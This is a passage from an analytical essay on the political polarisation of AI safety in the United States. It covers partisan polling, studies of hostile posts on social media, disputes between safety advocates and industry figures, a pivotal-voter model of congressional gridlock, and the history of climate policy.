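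In a May–June poll, YouGov showed people statements by Pope Leo XIV and by prominent AI leaders and critics without naming any of them. Americans who liked the pope agreed with his statements about AI at similar rates to those who disliked him. The poll resembles half of a cue experiment, which would also show the statements with his name attached to see whether agreement changed. The same design would work for an AI safety bill endorsed by Trump or by a leading Democrat.

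Republican voters have not simply copied Trump so far. In *Trump and AI*, 73% of them put safety first, but only 28% thought Trump did, while 42% thought he put innovation first. Asked about his handling of AI policy, 40% approved, 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure. So much uncertainty about a president of their own party suggests that many had not yet received or absorbed a clear cue.

That may be changing. The AP-NORC poll took place about two weeks after Amodei called on American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Trump has opposed a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. A smaller share of Republicans called AI development too fast in the AP-NORC poll than in YouGov's spring poll. They may be following Trump's lead, but the difference between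 pollsters could also explain the gap.

Saunders, a political scientist, describes two accounts of how a new issue divides the parties. In one, party leaders choose their positions and voters follow, as Edward Carmines and James Stimson argued about race after 1964. In the other, which Saunders and Alan Abramowitz have defended, leaders only make the choice clear, and voters move to the party that already matches their beliefs. If leaders cause the division, persuading a few of them to stay quiet or to endorse the other party's bill could keep AI out of party politics. But if it comes from voters' underlying beliefs about technology and regulation, bipartisan gestures will at best delay it. The evidence on AI does not settle which account is right, and both processes may be at work.

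### Divisions among politicians

Politicians and donors already disagree fiercely over AI, but both parties are split internally. Saunders places Elizabeth Warren, Bernie Sanders, the former antitrust regulator Lina Khan and several labour unions among the Democratic critics of AI. Democrats friendlier to AI include the donor Reid Hoffman and California's governor, Gavin Newsom. The Republican rift between populists and technology investors also divides officeholders, with Senator Josh Hawley siding with Steve Bannon and Vice President JD Vance with David Sacks.

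These groupings are rough and can change quickly. Newsom vetoed one AI safety bill and later signed another, SB 53. Elon Musk, whom Saunders lists among the pro-AI Republicans, endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September.

Saunders notes that Khan, a populist of the left, and Hawley, a populist of the right, describe the power of technology companies in similar terms but want different remedies. Khan mainly challenged mergers, while Hawley has concentrated on banning TikTok and changing the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Hawley has worked with a Democrat on AI, but on a modest measure, because it's easier to agree on collecting data than on what companies may build. Urwin (2026), in *AI Is Shaping Up to Be America's Next Political Fault Line*, describes the bill, which Hawley introduced with Senator Mark Warner to gather more data on how AI affects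 workers.

According to Saunders, Republicans who favour AI also have shared donors and direct access to the White House, which their Democratic counterparts lack and which help them act together despite their disagreements. This is partly why Republican policy can be much friendlier to the industry than Republican voters are.

The Democrats' approach to AI changed during 2026. In March, Urwin wrote that the party had no clear plan and that its members had refused to back Sanders's call for a moratorium on data centres. In May, the New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *One Issue Uniting Democrats and Republicans* (2026), wrote that politicians in both parties were beginning to "scramble" to address public unease. By the end of October, likely Democratic candidates for president were treating AI as a campaign issue.

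*Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports an analysis of 21 such Democrats by the research firm Upswing, which examined nearly 30,000 posts on X and 3,868 press releases from 1 January to 15 October. Mentions of technology nearly quadrupled in the posts and nearly tripled in the press releases, where only jobs and the economy came up more often. Reset Tech, a group that campaigns for technology regulation, commissioned the analysis and has an interest in showing that the subject wins votes. The count covers technology in general, including bans on phones in schools, and a mention need not be hostile. The analysis is therefore better evidence that Democrats are paying attention to technology than that they agree on a policy.

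Voters do not yet trust the Democrats much more than the Republicans on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more, 21% trusted the Republican Party more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would do better. But Rasmussen Reports described a significant Democratic advantage in the same month. The difference may come from how pollsters treat undecided people. AP-NORC let respondents answer "neither" or "both equally", and well over half did. A pollster who pressed the same people to choose could find a clear lead for one party.

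Republican leaders are still sending mixed signals on AI. Mills and Curi describe them as caught between Trump's support for the industry and their own worried voters, and name Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, as one of the most vocal advocates of state regulation. If the Democrats campaign against the AI industry in 2028 and the Republican nominee defends it, voters will get clear, opposed cues like those Cohen gave his students. A Republican nominee with DeSantis's views would make positions on AI much harder to sort by party.

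## How hostile argument about AI spreads on social media

Premise 2 is that hostile argument is one cause of polarisation over AI risk. People who believe this are usually thinking of social media, especially X (formerly Twitter), where AI specialists do much of their public arguing.

The proposed mechanism works roughly as follows. A safety advocate writes two posts about an AI bill, one explaining a clause and the other calling the bill's opponents paid shills. The insult draws more reactions, so X's ranking software, which favours posts that people react to, shows it to more users. Accelerationists who see it take its author for a typical safety advocate. They answer the insult and ignore the clause, and safety advocates who read those answers form an equally low opinion of accelerationists.

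Researchers have tested most of these steps, but almost always on quarrels between Democrats and Republicans.

### How hostile posts spread

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news organisations and members of Congress. They counted words that referred to the other political side, such as "Republican" or a Republican senator's name in a Democrat's post. Each additional such word was associated with about 67% more shares. Words about the other side predicted sharing nearly five times as strongly as negative words did.

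The count doesn't measure hostility directly, because it would also include a Democrat's praise for a Republican. But words about the other side strongly predicted "angry" reactions on Facebook, so few of these posts can have been praise. The study is also correlational, which is a bigger problem. Politicians may name their opponents most often when there is big news, and people share more of everything on those days.

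Ranking algorithms also increase the share of hostile posts that people see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for about 800 users in early 2023 with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. Among political posts, 46% of those the algorithm chose expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 38% in the chronological feed. Most of the hostility would have reached these users anyway, because they followed people who posted it.

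### What hostile posts do to readers

Readers also see more anger in posts than the people who wrote them felt. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility* (2023), Brady and colleagues messaged Twitter users shortly after they had posted about politics and asked how outraged they had been when posting. Other people then read the same posts and, on average, overestimated the outrage. Those who used social media a lot to learn about politics overestimated it most. In follow-up experiments, participants who saw feeds full of posts that readers tend to misjudge thought the whole group was angrier and more extreme. This fits the finding by Dias and colleagues that people underestimate how varied opinion is within each party.

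There is much less evidence that each side then answers the worst version of the other. The closest evidence comes from *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression online* (Brady and colleagues, 2021), which followed 7,331 Twitter users. Those who received more likes and shares than usual for an outraged post tended to express more outrage later. That explains why someone keeps posting insults, but not whom they choose to answer.

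The best test of the whole sequence is an experiment on X during the 2024 presidential campaign, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025). A browser extension reordered people's feeds as they scrolled, using a language model to pick out posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or contempt for democratic norms. For ten days, it moved these posts down the feed for some of the 1,256 participants and up for others. Seeing fewer of them made people feel about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-degree thermometer, and seeing more made them feel about 2 degrees colder.

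The average rating of the opposite party fell by 22 degrees between 1978 and 2024, so a 2-degree change equals about four years of decline at that pace. Nobody knows whether the change would last or grow beyond ten days.

### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

Much larger experiments around the 2020 election found no such effect. Academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to change what consenting users saw. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. These people spent less time on the sites, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil content, but their opinions on issues and their feelings about the other party did not change measurably. In *Like-minded sources on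 Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no effect on any of eight measures of attitudes. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave the sites for six weeks, which did not significantly reduce polarisation.

These results conflict less with the X experiment than they seem to. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations. If ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of around 20 degrees, the 2-degree shift on X is about 0.1 standard deviations, which their study could have missed.

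The experiments also changed different things. A chronological feed removed some uncivil posts but added political and untrustworthy ones, which might have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the hostile posts. The difference between the platforms is a less likely explanation. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds and also found no significant effect on affective polarisation. Meta also made emergency changes to its ranking around the 2020 election, which may have made its ordinary feed milder than usual and so reduced the contrast with the chronological one.

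The experiments suggest that hostile posts make people dislike the other party slightly more, and that large changes to a feed can leave their opinions on issues unchanged. This modestly supports premise 2 for party politics, but it is harder to judge whether the premise holds for AI. Most Americans have a party but few belong to an AI camp, so an insult aimed at "doomers" may mean nothing to them. The specialists who do belong to a camp use X heavily and know one another by name. The effect on them might be much larger than 2 degrees, but nobody has tested this.

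### The quarrel over the pause letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Many AI ethics researchers objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and ignored harms that the industry was already causing.

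*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) lists what each side held against the other. Ethics researchers said that safety advocates belittled their work as dumb or as a bid for status. Some ethics researchers had lost their jobs for raising concerns about AI, often at companies that later invested heavily in preventing AI takeover, and had watched safety advocates gloat over their own press coverage. They thought that talk of extinction had "hijacked" the attention of regulators and funders and helped companies to recruit. They also called the science sloppy, saying that safety advocates did not explain how AI would kill everyone, drew bad analogies with nuclear weapons and stated guesses as certainties. They accused safety advocates of elitism, arguing that rich people are unlikely to suffer from AI unless everyone else does first.

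Safety advocates replied that ethics researchers had no sound argument for dismissing the risk of uncontrollable AI, and that fixing only today's harms might be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. They resented critics calling their concerns "fearmongering", a "fetish" and a pseudo-religion. They thought that anyone who called language models "spicy autocorrect" had not considered what such systems might become. Some said that raising the subject had hurt their job prospects. Advocates particularly objected to the claim that their concerns were rooted in racism or eugenics, and to the acronym TESCREAL, which critics use to condemn seven overlapping movements at once.

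To protect individuals, the paper withholds some of its references, including the source for the remark that ethics concerns are dumb, so readers cannot check all of its claims.

Much of the list looks like a result of the proposed mechanism, with each side quoting the other's rudest members. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* blames both traditional and social media for exaggerating the conflict, but it also identifies a real disagreement. Safety advocates generally think that uncontrollable AI will become possible if the technology keeps developing, while ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible will naturally wonder why an intelligent person would keep warning about extinction, and money and vanity are obvious explanations. In that case, the disagreement causes the hostility, and being more polite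 would not resolve the disagreement.

Some of the offence came from manners. According to the paper, safety advocates went to ethics conferences and bluntly asked people why they dismissed the danger. Such bluntness is normal in the safety community, but the ethics researchers felt interrogated. A different tone could have prevented that, which might have mattered because both groups believed that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility for AI seriously.

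The quarrel about uncontrollable AI did not follow party lines, with people from the left and the right on both sides. A year later, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas wrote in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* that the perceived split still affected whom people in the field trusted and worked with. The most likely harm was therefore a weaker alliance for regulation. The paper cites climate change and the Covid pandemic as warnings of what division can do, but gives no evidence that the quarrel stopped any AI rule.

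### October 2025

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Regulatory capture is when companies bend regulation to serve themselves, for instance by backing rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said he was afraid of the technology he was helping to build.

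In the same month, Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode, a small non-profit, had campaigned for California's SB 53 and had filed a brief supporting part of Elon Musk's case against OpenAI. Calvin accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company had good reason to ask who was funding Encode and whether Musk was involved. OpenAI had also sent subpoenas to several other groups that had criticised it.

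In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Turning a Blind Eye* (23 October 2025), Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House earlier that year, warned that AI policy seemed to be "negatively polarizing" between accelerationists and "safetyists". He thought this made productive compromise impossible. He wrote that safety advocates were obsessing about the accelerationists' coming super PACs, while accelerationists were fretting about SB 53, a law he considered mostly harmless and in many ways good. He thought both camps were overlooking defenders of the status quo, who in his view usually drive politics.

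Ball's description resembles the last step of the mechanism, in which each camp reacts to whatever it finds most alarming about the other. But this was an insider's impression, and he did not test whether any accelerationists opposed SB 53 because safety advocates liked it.

In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht offers another explanation for Sacks's choice of target, one unrelated to social media. Populists who worry about jobs and children are more hostile to technology than safety advocates are, yet Sacks attacked safety advocates more. Leicht suggests that he did so because it carried less political risk. No Republican senators belonged to the AI safety movement, whereas attacking people who worry about jobs or mental health would have started a fight with powerful members of his own party. Leicht also blames old Silicon Valley feuds and the safety movement's own mistakes. If Leicht is right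 about the main reason, the hostility came from the make-up of the Republican coalition, and the safety movement would still have been the easiest target if it had been more polite.

### The backlash of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. His warning had 173 million views by 25 September, and the size of its audience alarmed the AI companies before the midterms.

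Coxon's claims were fairly specific. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He also said that researchers saw the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not make such decisions alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

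Many of the replies were about Coxon and his associates. Goertzel (2026), himself an AI researcher, accepted in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon was sincere and technically gifted, but described him as a long-standing believer in AI doom whose network had helped him stage the resignation for the media. Effective altruism, the movement behind the Effective Altruism Forum, has funded much AI safety work. Critics then attacked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared safety experts to the "censorship industry" and complained that METR's chief executive had argued for open borders. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic", and President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

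Johnston (2026) investigated the source of the backlash against AI safety in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an article in Model Republic, a newsletter about the AI industry's political influence. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law could take the place of regulation. People had made all of these arguments before, but each spiked right after Coxon resigned.

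Johnston concluded that a network of accounts linked to the AI industry and the White House had produced and spread much of the material. The network included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a super PAC it helps to fund called Leading the Future, the *All-In* podcast and the White House itself. He also found prolific critics with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and a few on the left who dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

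The analysis is good evidence about the timing of the backlash and who took part, but weak evidence that the industry was responsible for most of it. Johnston picked accounts because they were promoting these arguments, so his sample cannot show what share of all such posts came from people with industry ties. The sudden spike could have come from a coordinated campaign or from many people reacting to the same major news story. An account can also have ties to a company without taking instructions from it.

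Johnston is also a party to the dispute. He works for the Midas Project, a watchdog that criticises AI companies and received one of OpenAI's subpoenas in 2025. He did not run the same analysis on accounts that promoted Coxon's warning, although he acknowledges that well-funded groups were spreading that message too. A better study would take a random sample of all posts about AI safety from those weeks, have people rate their hostility without knowing who wrote them, and compare the two sides.

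### The charge of regulatory capture returns

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published a plan for laws to slow the most advanced AI development. Sacks again called it "regulatory capture", but this time he gave a reason that others could examine. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that the plan would impose fixed costs, which a large company with a single family of models can absorb. He thought the plan would not work at all for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

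If an audit costs $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on the audit, and a start-up with $10 million spends half. An exemption for small companies, like the one in SB 53, would answer much of the objection. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially those that people can download and modify. So the exchange included an argument about policy as well as an accusation about motive, and people could have settled part of it without deciding whether Amodei was sincere.

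Critics on the left, as well as on Sacks's side, were suspicious of the big companies. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, written for the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, Hallas (2026) reported critics' view that the safety push was meant to sideline American companies that favour more open models. Hostility to Amodei's plan could therefore cross party lines, with a Democrat distrusting it because it might be too weak and a Republican because it might be too strict.

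### Money behind the posts

Some political posts about AI that look spontaneous come from paid campaigns. According to the newsletter Obsolete, marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. The client was Build American AI, a non-profit linked to Leading the Future. In January 2026, more than a dozen conservative influencers attacked a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, found their posts suspiciously similar. This suggests coordination but doesn't prove that anyone paid the influencers.

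Neither example involves insults aimed at safety advocates, so the two show only that the industry's allies had the means to manufacture a backlash. The budgets were large enough. In April 2026, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). By June, AI-focused super PACs had spent $43.3 million on congressional races (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026).

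Supporters of AI safety rules have money as well. Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, which backs such rules and had raised at least $50 million by April, according to Sludge's *AI super PACs are unleashing millions to tilt primaries in their favor* (2026). Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises safety groups for concealing some of their donors. By October, the balance had shifted. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that Leading the Future had received no new donations in the previous quarter and that safety groups had become a major source of campaign money.

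### Whether the hostility divided anyone

There is little evidence that the quarrels of 2023 and 2025 changed public opinion. Pew found Republicans and Democrats almost equally concerned about AI in June 2025, two years after the pause letter, and few voters would have recognised the names of the people involved.

September 2026 was different because the argument reached a mass audience. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that the salience of AI rose more in one week than in the whole previous year. The backlash may also have contributed to the wider gap between the parties in that month's polling, but so may Trump's opposition to a slowdown. When a president calls a danger a hoax, he insults the people who warn of it and also signals his party's position to his supporters, which can change their views even without an insult. To separate the effects of the insult and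 the signal, a researcher could show some Republicans a polite statement of Trump's position and others a contemptuous one. If both groups' views shifted equally, that would suggest the hostility had no additional effect.

A more plausible version of premise 2 concerns the few thousand specialists, officials and donors who write the bills, advise the politicians and pay for the campaigns. Many of them read X all day. A White House adviser who thinks safety groups are a front for Anthropic has little reason to meet them. A donor who feels threatened may start a super PAC, and Leicht warned that pushing too hard with such money would lead the other side to spend too. Anthropic's $20 million came a few months after Sacks's first attack, but Anthropic may have been responding instead to Leading the Future, which had announced more than $100 million in August 2025, before that attack.

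Sacks and Kwon also had reasons to fight that did not depend on anyone's tone. Sacks wanted light regulation, and OpenAI was defending itself in court. If interests like these pay for hostile posts that turn Republicans against AI rules, premise 2 is still true, because the posts contribute to the division. But safety advocates could not prevent that division by being more polite, since the people paying for the posts would have no reason to stop.

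## Whether polarised issues get less legislation

Polarisation makes it harder for the United States Congress to pass laws, yet several of the biggest laws of recent years dealt with polarised issues. Premise 3 therefore describes a tendency that has exceptions. How much polarisation hurts a bill's chances depends on whose agreement the bill needs, and on whether those people object to its contents or to the party that proposed it.

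### The vote that decides

Opponents of a bill in the Senate can filibuster, which means prolonging debate to prevent a vote. Ending a filibuster takes 60 of the 100 votes, so most bills need that many to pass. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Krehbiel argues in *Pivotal Politics* that a bill's passage therefore depends on the member whose vote ends the filibuster or overrides the veto, not the member whose vote completes a simple majority. On this theory, gridlock is normal even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

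Suppose the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 (no rules, as at present) to 10. Each member of a chamber has a favourite level and prefers whichever option is closer to it. The median member, with half the chamber on either side, wants 5. The pivot, the member whose vote completes the supermajority, wants a lower level, x.

The pivot prefers whichever option is closer to their favourite level of strictness, x. Having no rules is x away from that level, and a bill of strictness b, if it is stricter than x, is b − x away. So they prefer the bill when b − x is less than x, which means when b is below 2x.

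If x is 3, the pivot will accept anything below 6, so the median member's bill of 5 passes. If x is 1, a bill of 5 is 4 away from what the pivot wants, while having no rules is only 1 away. The pivot blocks the bill, and nothing stricter than 2 can pass. In this example, disagreement about policy produces a weak law even though nobody dislikes anybody.

Now suppose the other party would get the credit for the bill, and the pivot loses c, in the same units, by giving it this win. The pivot's gain from the bill itself is x minus the distance between b and x, so it is at most x, when the bill is exactly the one they want. If x is 1 and c is 1.5, even that bill leaves the pivot 0.5 worse off, so no bill passes.

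| Pivot's favourite level (x) | Cost of giving the other party a win (c) | Strictest law that passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 5, the median member's choice |
| 3 | 1.5 | just under 4.5 |
| 1 | 0 | just under 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | none |

Policy disagreement weakens laws, and party rivalry can stop them. When c is larger than x, watering the bill down doesn't help, because the pivot is no longer objecting to its contents. For a bill to pass, the sponsors would have to share the credit or voters would have to start punishing obstruction. After a frightening AI accident, blocking a bill might hurt the pivot more than giving the sponsors a win, which would make c negative. With x at 1 and c at −1, any bill below 3 could pass.

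The model also implies that passing a weak law now and strengthening it later may not work. Suppose a law of strictness 2 is in force, the pivot wants 1 and the median member still wants 5. The pivot blocks any tightening of the law, and the majority blocks any relaxation. A law at any other level between 1 and 5 is stuck in the same way. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare call this range the gridlock interval, and the wider it is, the less a legislature gets done. Polarisation widens it by moving the pivot away from the median member.

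It is hard to measure c in a real legislature, because leaders rarely hold votes they expect to lose. Broockman and Butler, in *Partisan Obstruction in Antimajoritarian Institutions*, give the example of Republican senators who in 2010 helped defeat a deficit task force they had recommended, reportedly because President Obama had embraced it. They also ran an experiment with 621 American city officials, who read about a plan to swap part of a city's sales tax for a petrol tax, or the reverse. Officials gave the plan on average a 39% chance of being the right decision when councillors from their own party proposed it, and 26% when councillors from the other party did. Reversing the direction of the tax swap changed their estimates by about as much.

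This shows that party labels matter to politicians, but it doesn't measure c. The officials were making snap judgements about a minor policy, and Broockman and Butler interpret the result as a mental shortcut in which a busy politician assumes that the other party's ideas are probably bad. The scenario also had a mayor from the opposing party speak against the plan, so officials were responding to two cues. Still, the shortcut should worry anyone drafting an AI bill, since few legislators can judge such a bill on its technical merits.

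### Gridlock since 1947

In *Polarized We Govern?*, Binder (2014) measured gridlock in each two-year Congress from 1947 to 2012. She identified issues from unsigned New York Times editorials, counted an issue as salient if at least four editorials discussed it, and checked whether Congress and the president acted on it. Deadlock rose over the period, reaching 71% of salient issues in 2011–12 and roughly tying 1999–2000 for the highest rate since the Second World War. Congress deadlocked more often when the parties were further apart, when there were fewer moderates, and when the House and Senate disagreed.

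The 71% may be too low, because Binder counted half-measures as successes, such as a two-year highway bill that put off the question of how to pay for the roads. But her list reflects what one newspaper's editorial board thought Congress should do, and a conservative might be glad that Congress didn't act on some of those issues. She also had only 33 Congresses to compare, and much else in American politics changed as the parties moved apart.

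Factors other than polarisation had a large effect on deadlock in two of her Congresses. In 2009–10 the parties were already far apart, but the Democrats had large majorities and passed an economic stimulus, health care reform and new financial regulation. The deadlock rate was nearly 30 percentage points lower than in the following Congress, when Republicans held the House. In 2001–02 the rate was only 34%, largely because of the attacks of 11 September. Congress acted on all eight salient issues arising from the attacks, and deadlocked on just under half of the rest. A crisis can evidently overcome polarisation for a while, but only on issues related to the crisis.

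The best-known evidence against premise 3 is David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern*, which listed the landmark laws of each Congress from 1946 to 1990 and found that about as many passed when the parties shared power as when one party controlled both Congress and the White House. But government can be divided without being polarised. For most of those years the parties had not yet sorted by ideology, so a president could find allies in the other party. Mayhew's result shows that opposing parties can legislate together, but it doesn't show whether they still can after sorting.

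Curry and Lee's *Non-Party Government* examined votes on bills that became law between 1973 and 2016, a period that includes the years after the parties sorted. In every Congress of that period, more than 71% of the House minority, on average, voted for these bills when the House first passed them. For landmark laws, the figure was 66%. Neither figure showed a clear downward trend as the parties moved apart. According to the University of Maryland, the majority party achieved a clear win without help from the minority on only 10 of 254 priorities, or 4%.

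These figures cover only bills that passed, so they do not show that polarisation is harmless. Suppose Congress would otherwise pass 20 bills, ten with support from both parties and ten with support from only one. If polarisation blocked the ten one-party bills, every law passed would be bipartisan, but Congress would have passed half as many.

The failures matter more for premise 3. Between 1985 and 2016, majority parties got nothing on 49% of their priorities, and this share rose over time. *One Obstacle among Many* (Curry and Lee, 2022) extended the data to 284 priorities up to 2020 and looked at where in the process each failed bill was stopped. The failure rate was 43% when one party controlled both Congress and the White House and 51% when it did not, a difference small enough to be chance. When one party controlled both, the filibuster accounted for only a third of its failures, and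 disagreement within the party accounted for the rest.

Both research teams find more failure in recent decades, but they disagree about how much of it to blame on the other party. A study of the 2023–24 Congress, described in The Fulcrum, supports the second view. That Congress passed fewer major laws than any other in the modern era, which the study attributes to a breakdown within the governing majority as well as conflict between the parties. A Democratic majority would therefore not guarantee strong AI rules, even without a filibuster or a veto, because its industry-friendly members and its populists want different things.

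Gridlock may also cause polarisation. Researchers writing in ProMarket argue, from a theoretical model and an experiment, that gridlock makes moderate voters more willing to elect extreme candidates from their own party. If so, this effect explains some of the correlation between polarisation and gridlock, which weakens the evidence for premise 3. But it would also mean that a stalled AI bill could make the next one harder to pass.

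### Whether quiet issues do better

Presidents tend to divide Congress on the issues they champion. Frances Lee's *Dividers, not uniters* (2008) examined Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found that the parties were further apart on items from the president's agenda than on others, even after allowing for subject matter. Members of the president's party benefit when the president succeeds, while members of the other party gain little and may lose. In the model, a president's attention raises c.

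In 2021 the newsletter Slow Boring developed this into a theory of "Secret Congress", which holds that Congress passes bipartisan laws because the public isn't paying attention. On a famous issue, letting a bill pass gives the president a victory, and a legislator who votes for it risks a challenge from within their own party. On an obscure issue, nobody tracks which side won. The newsletter's examples include a rewrite of federal schools policy, a law against money laundering and, in 2020, $35 billion for clean-energy research and cuts to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that strongly warm the climate. Nobody called the 2020 measures a climate bill, and Donald Trump signed them.

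The theory still has defenders, including Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, interviewed in *The Best-Kept Secret in Washington* (Kosar and Guida, 2026). But a list of low-profile successes can't test the theory unless low-profile failures are counted too, and Binder's data include both. Congress deadlocked on about 54% of the issues that got a single editorial and about 43% of those that got five or more. Obscure bills often face no opposition, but they may also lack anyone pushing to pass them.

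Binder's result does not refute the theory, because the margins of error overlap and most of the data comes from years before the parties had sorted by ideology, whereas Secret Congress is a claim about recent politics. Editorial writers may also pay more attention to bills that are about to pass. The infrastructure law of 2021 is a better counterexample. President Biden championed it and journalists covered the negotiations closely, yet 19 Republican senators voted for it. Both parties could easily take credit for roads and bridges, which may matter more than secrecy.

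If the theory is even partly right, the best time to pass a technical AI law was before September 2026, when few voters were thinking about the subject. Advocates who publicise the danger lose whatever advantage obscurity offers and have to make up for it with public pressure.

### What happened on climate change

The history of climate policy gives some support to the claim that polarisation prevents action, but less than people usually assume. Climate change is the example people most often use to support this claim. *AI safety can't afford a second cause* relies on this example, as do many forum discussions of AI politics.

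American voters grew divided over global warming. In 1997, just under half of both Democrats and Republicans thought its effects had already begun, according to Gallup polls that Dunlap and McCright (2008) analysed in *A Widening Gap*. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about four in ten Republicans. In Pew's polls, the share of Republicans who saw solid evidence that the earth was warming fell from 62% in 2007 to 35% in 2009, although the scientific evidence had become stronger.

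In the 1990s, both parties in Congress opposed costly limits on emissions, which suggests that polarisation was not the main obstacle to action on climate change. The Senate approved the United Nations climate convention in 1992, but that treaty set no binding limits. In July 1997, when the Kyoto Protocol was about to set some, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to ratify it.

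That suggests another explanation for the timeline. People can easily agree about a problem while nobody is asking them to give anything up. Once serious proposals arrive, the people who would lose out organise against them, and the issue becomes both more polarised and harder to legislate on. Some of the apparent effect of polarisation would then be due to the sacrifices the proposals require. Americans' present agreement about AI rules may be similarly untested, since no federal law has yet made them choose between safety and something they want.

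Companies that expected to lose money did organise. In the 1990s, oil, coal and car companies worked through the Global Climate Coalition to oppose binding limits. In 1998, a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan to persuade ordinary citizens that climate science was uncertain. Later, Americans for Prosperity, a campaign group founded by the Koch brothers, whose family business includes oil refining, got hundreds of politicians to pledge to oppose any climate law that would raise government revenue. Bob Inglis, a conservative congressman from South Carolina who supported a carbon tax, lost his Republican primary in 2010, which gave other Republicans a rough idea of how large c was.

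Industry money can also block a bill without changing voters' minds. In *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019), Meng and Rode estimated that lobbying lowered the chance of passing the main climate bill of 2009–10 by 13 percentage points. This resembles Amodei's other explanation for the shortage of AI rules, that too much money is at stake.

Party leaders contributed to the division too. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000) surveyed Americans before and after the Clinton White House campaigned on global warming in the autumn of 1997. Overall opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart. Merkley and Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, compared decades of news coverage with polls and concluded that Republican voters had become more sceptical of climate change partly in reaction to prominent Democrats, such as Al Gore, who spoke out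 about it. This reaction against the other party, called negative polarisation, can happen even when the debate is civil.

By 2009 the division was making legislation harder to pass, although the opposing party was not the only obstacle. The House narrowly passed a bill to limit emissions and let companies trade permits. As Curry and Lee point out, the Democrats held 256 seats but still needed Republican votes, because so many of their own members opposed the bill. In the Senate, Democrats from coal and oil states were expected to vote no, so the bill's supporters needed between three and five Republicans. They did not find them, and the bill never reached a vote there. Three Republicans should have been easy to find in a less polarised Senate, but supporters would not have needed them if the Democrats had been united.

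### Laws that one party passed

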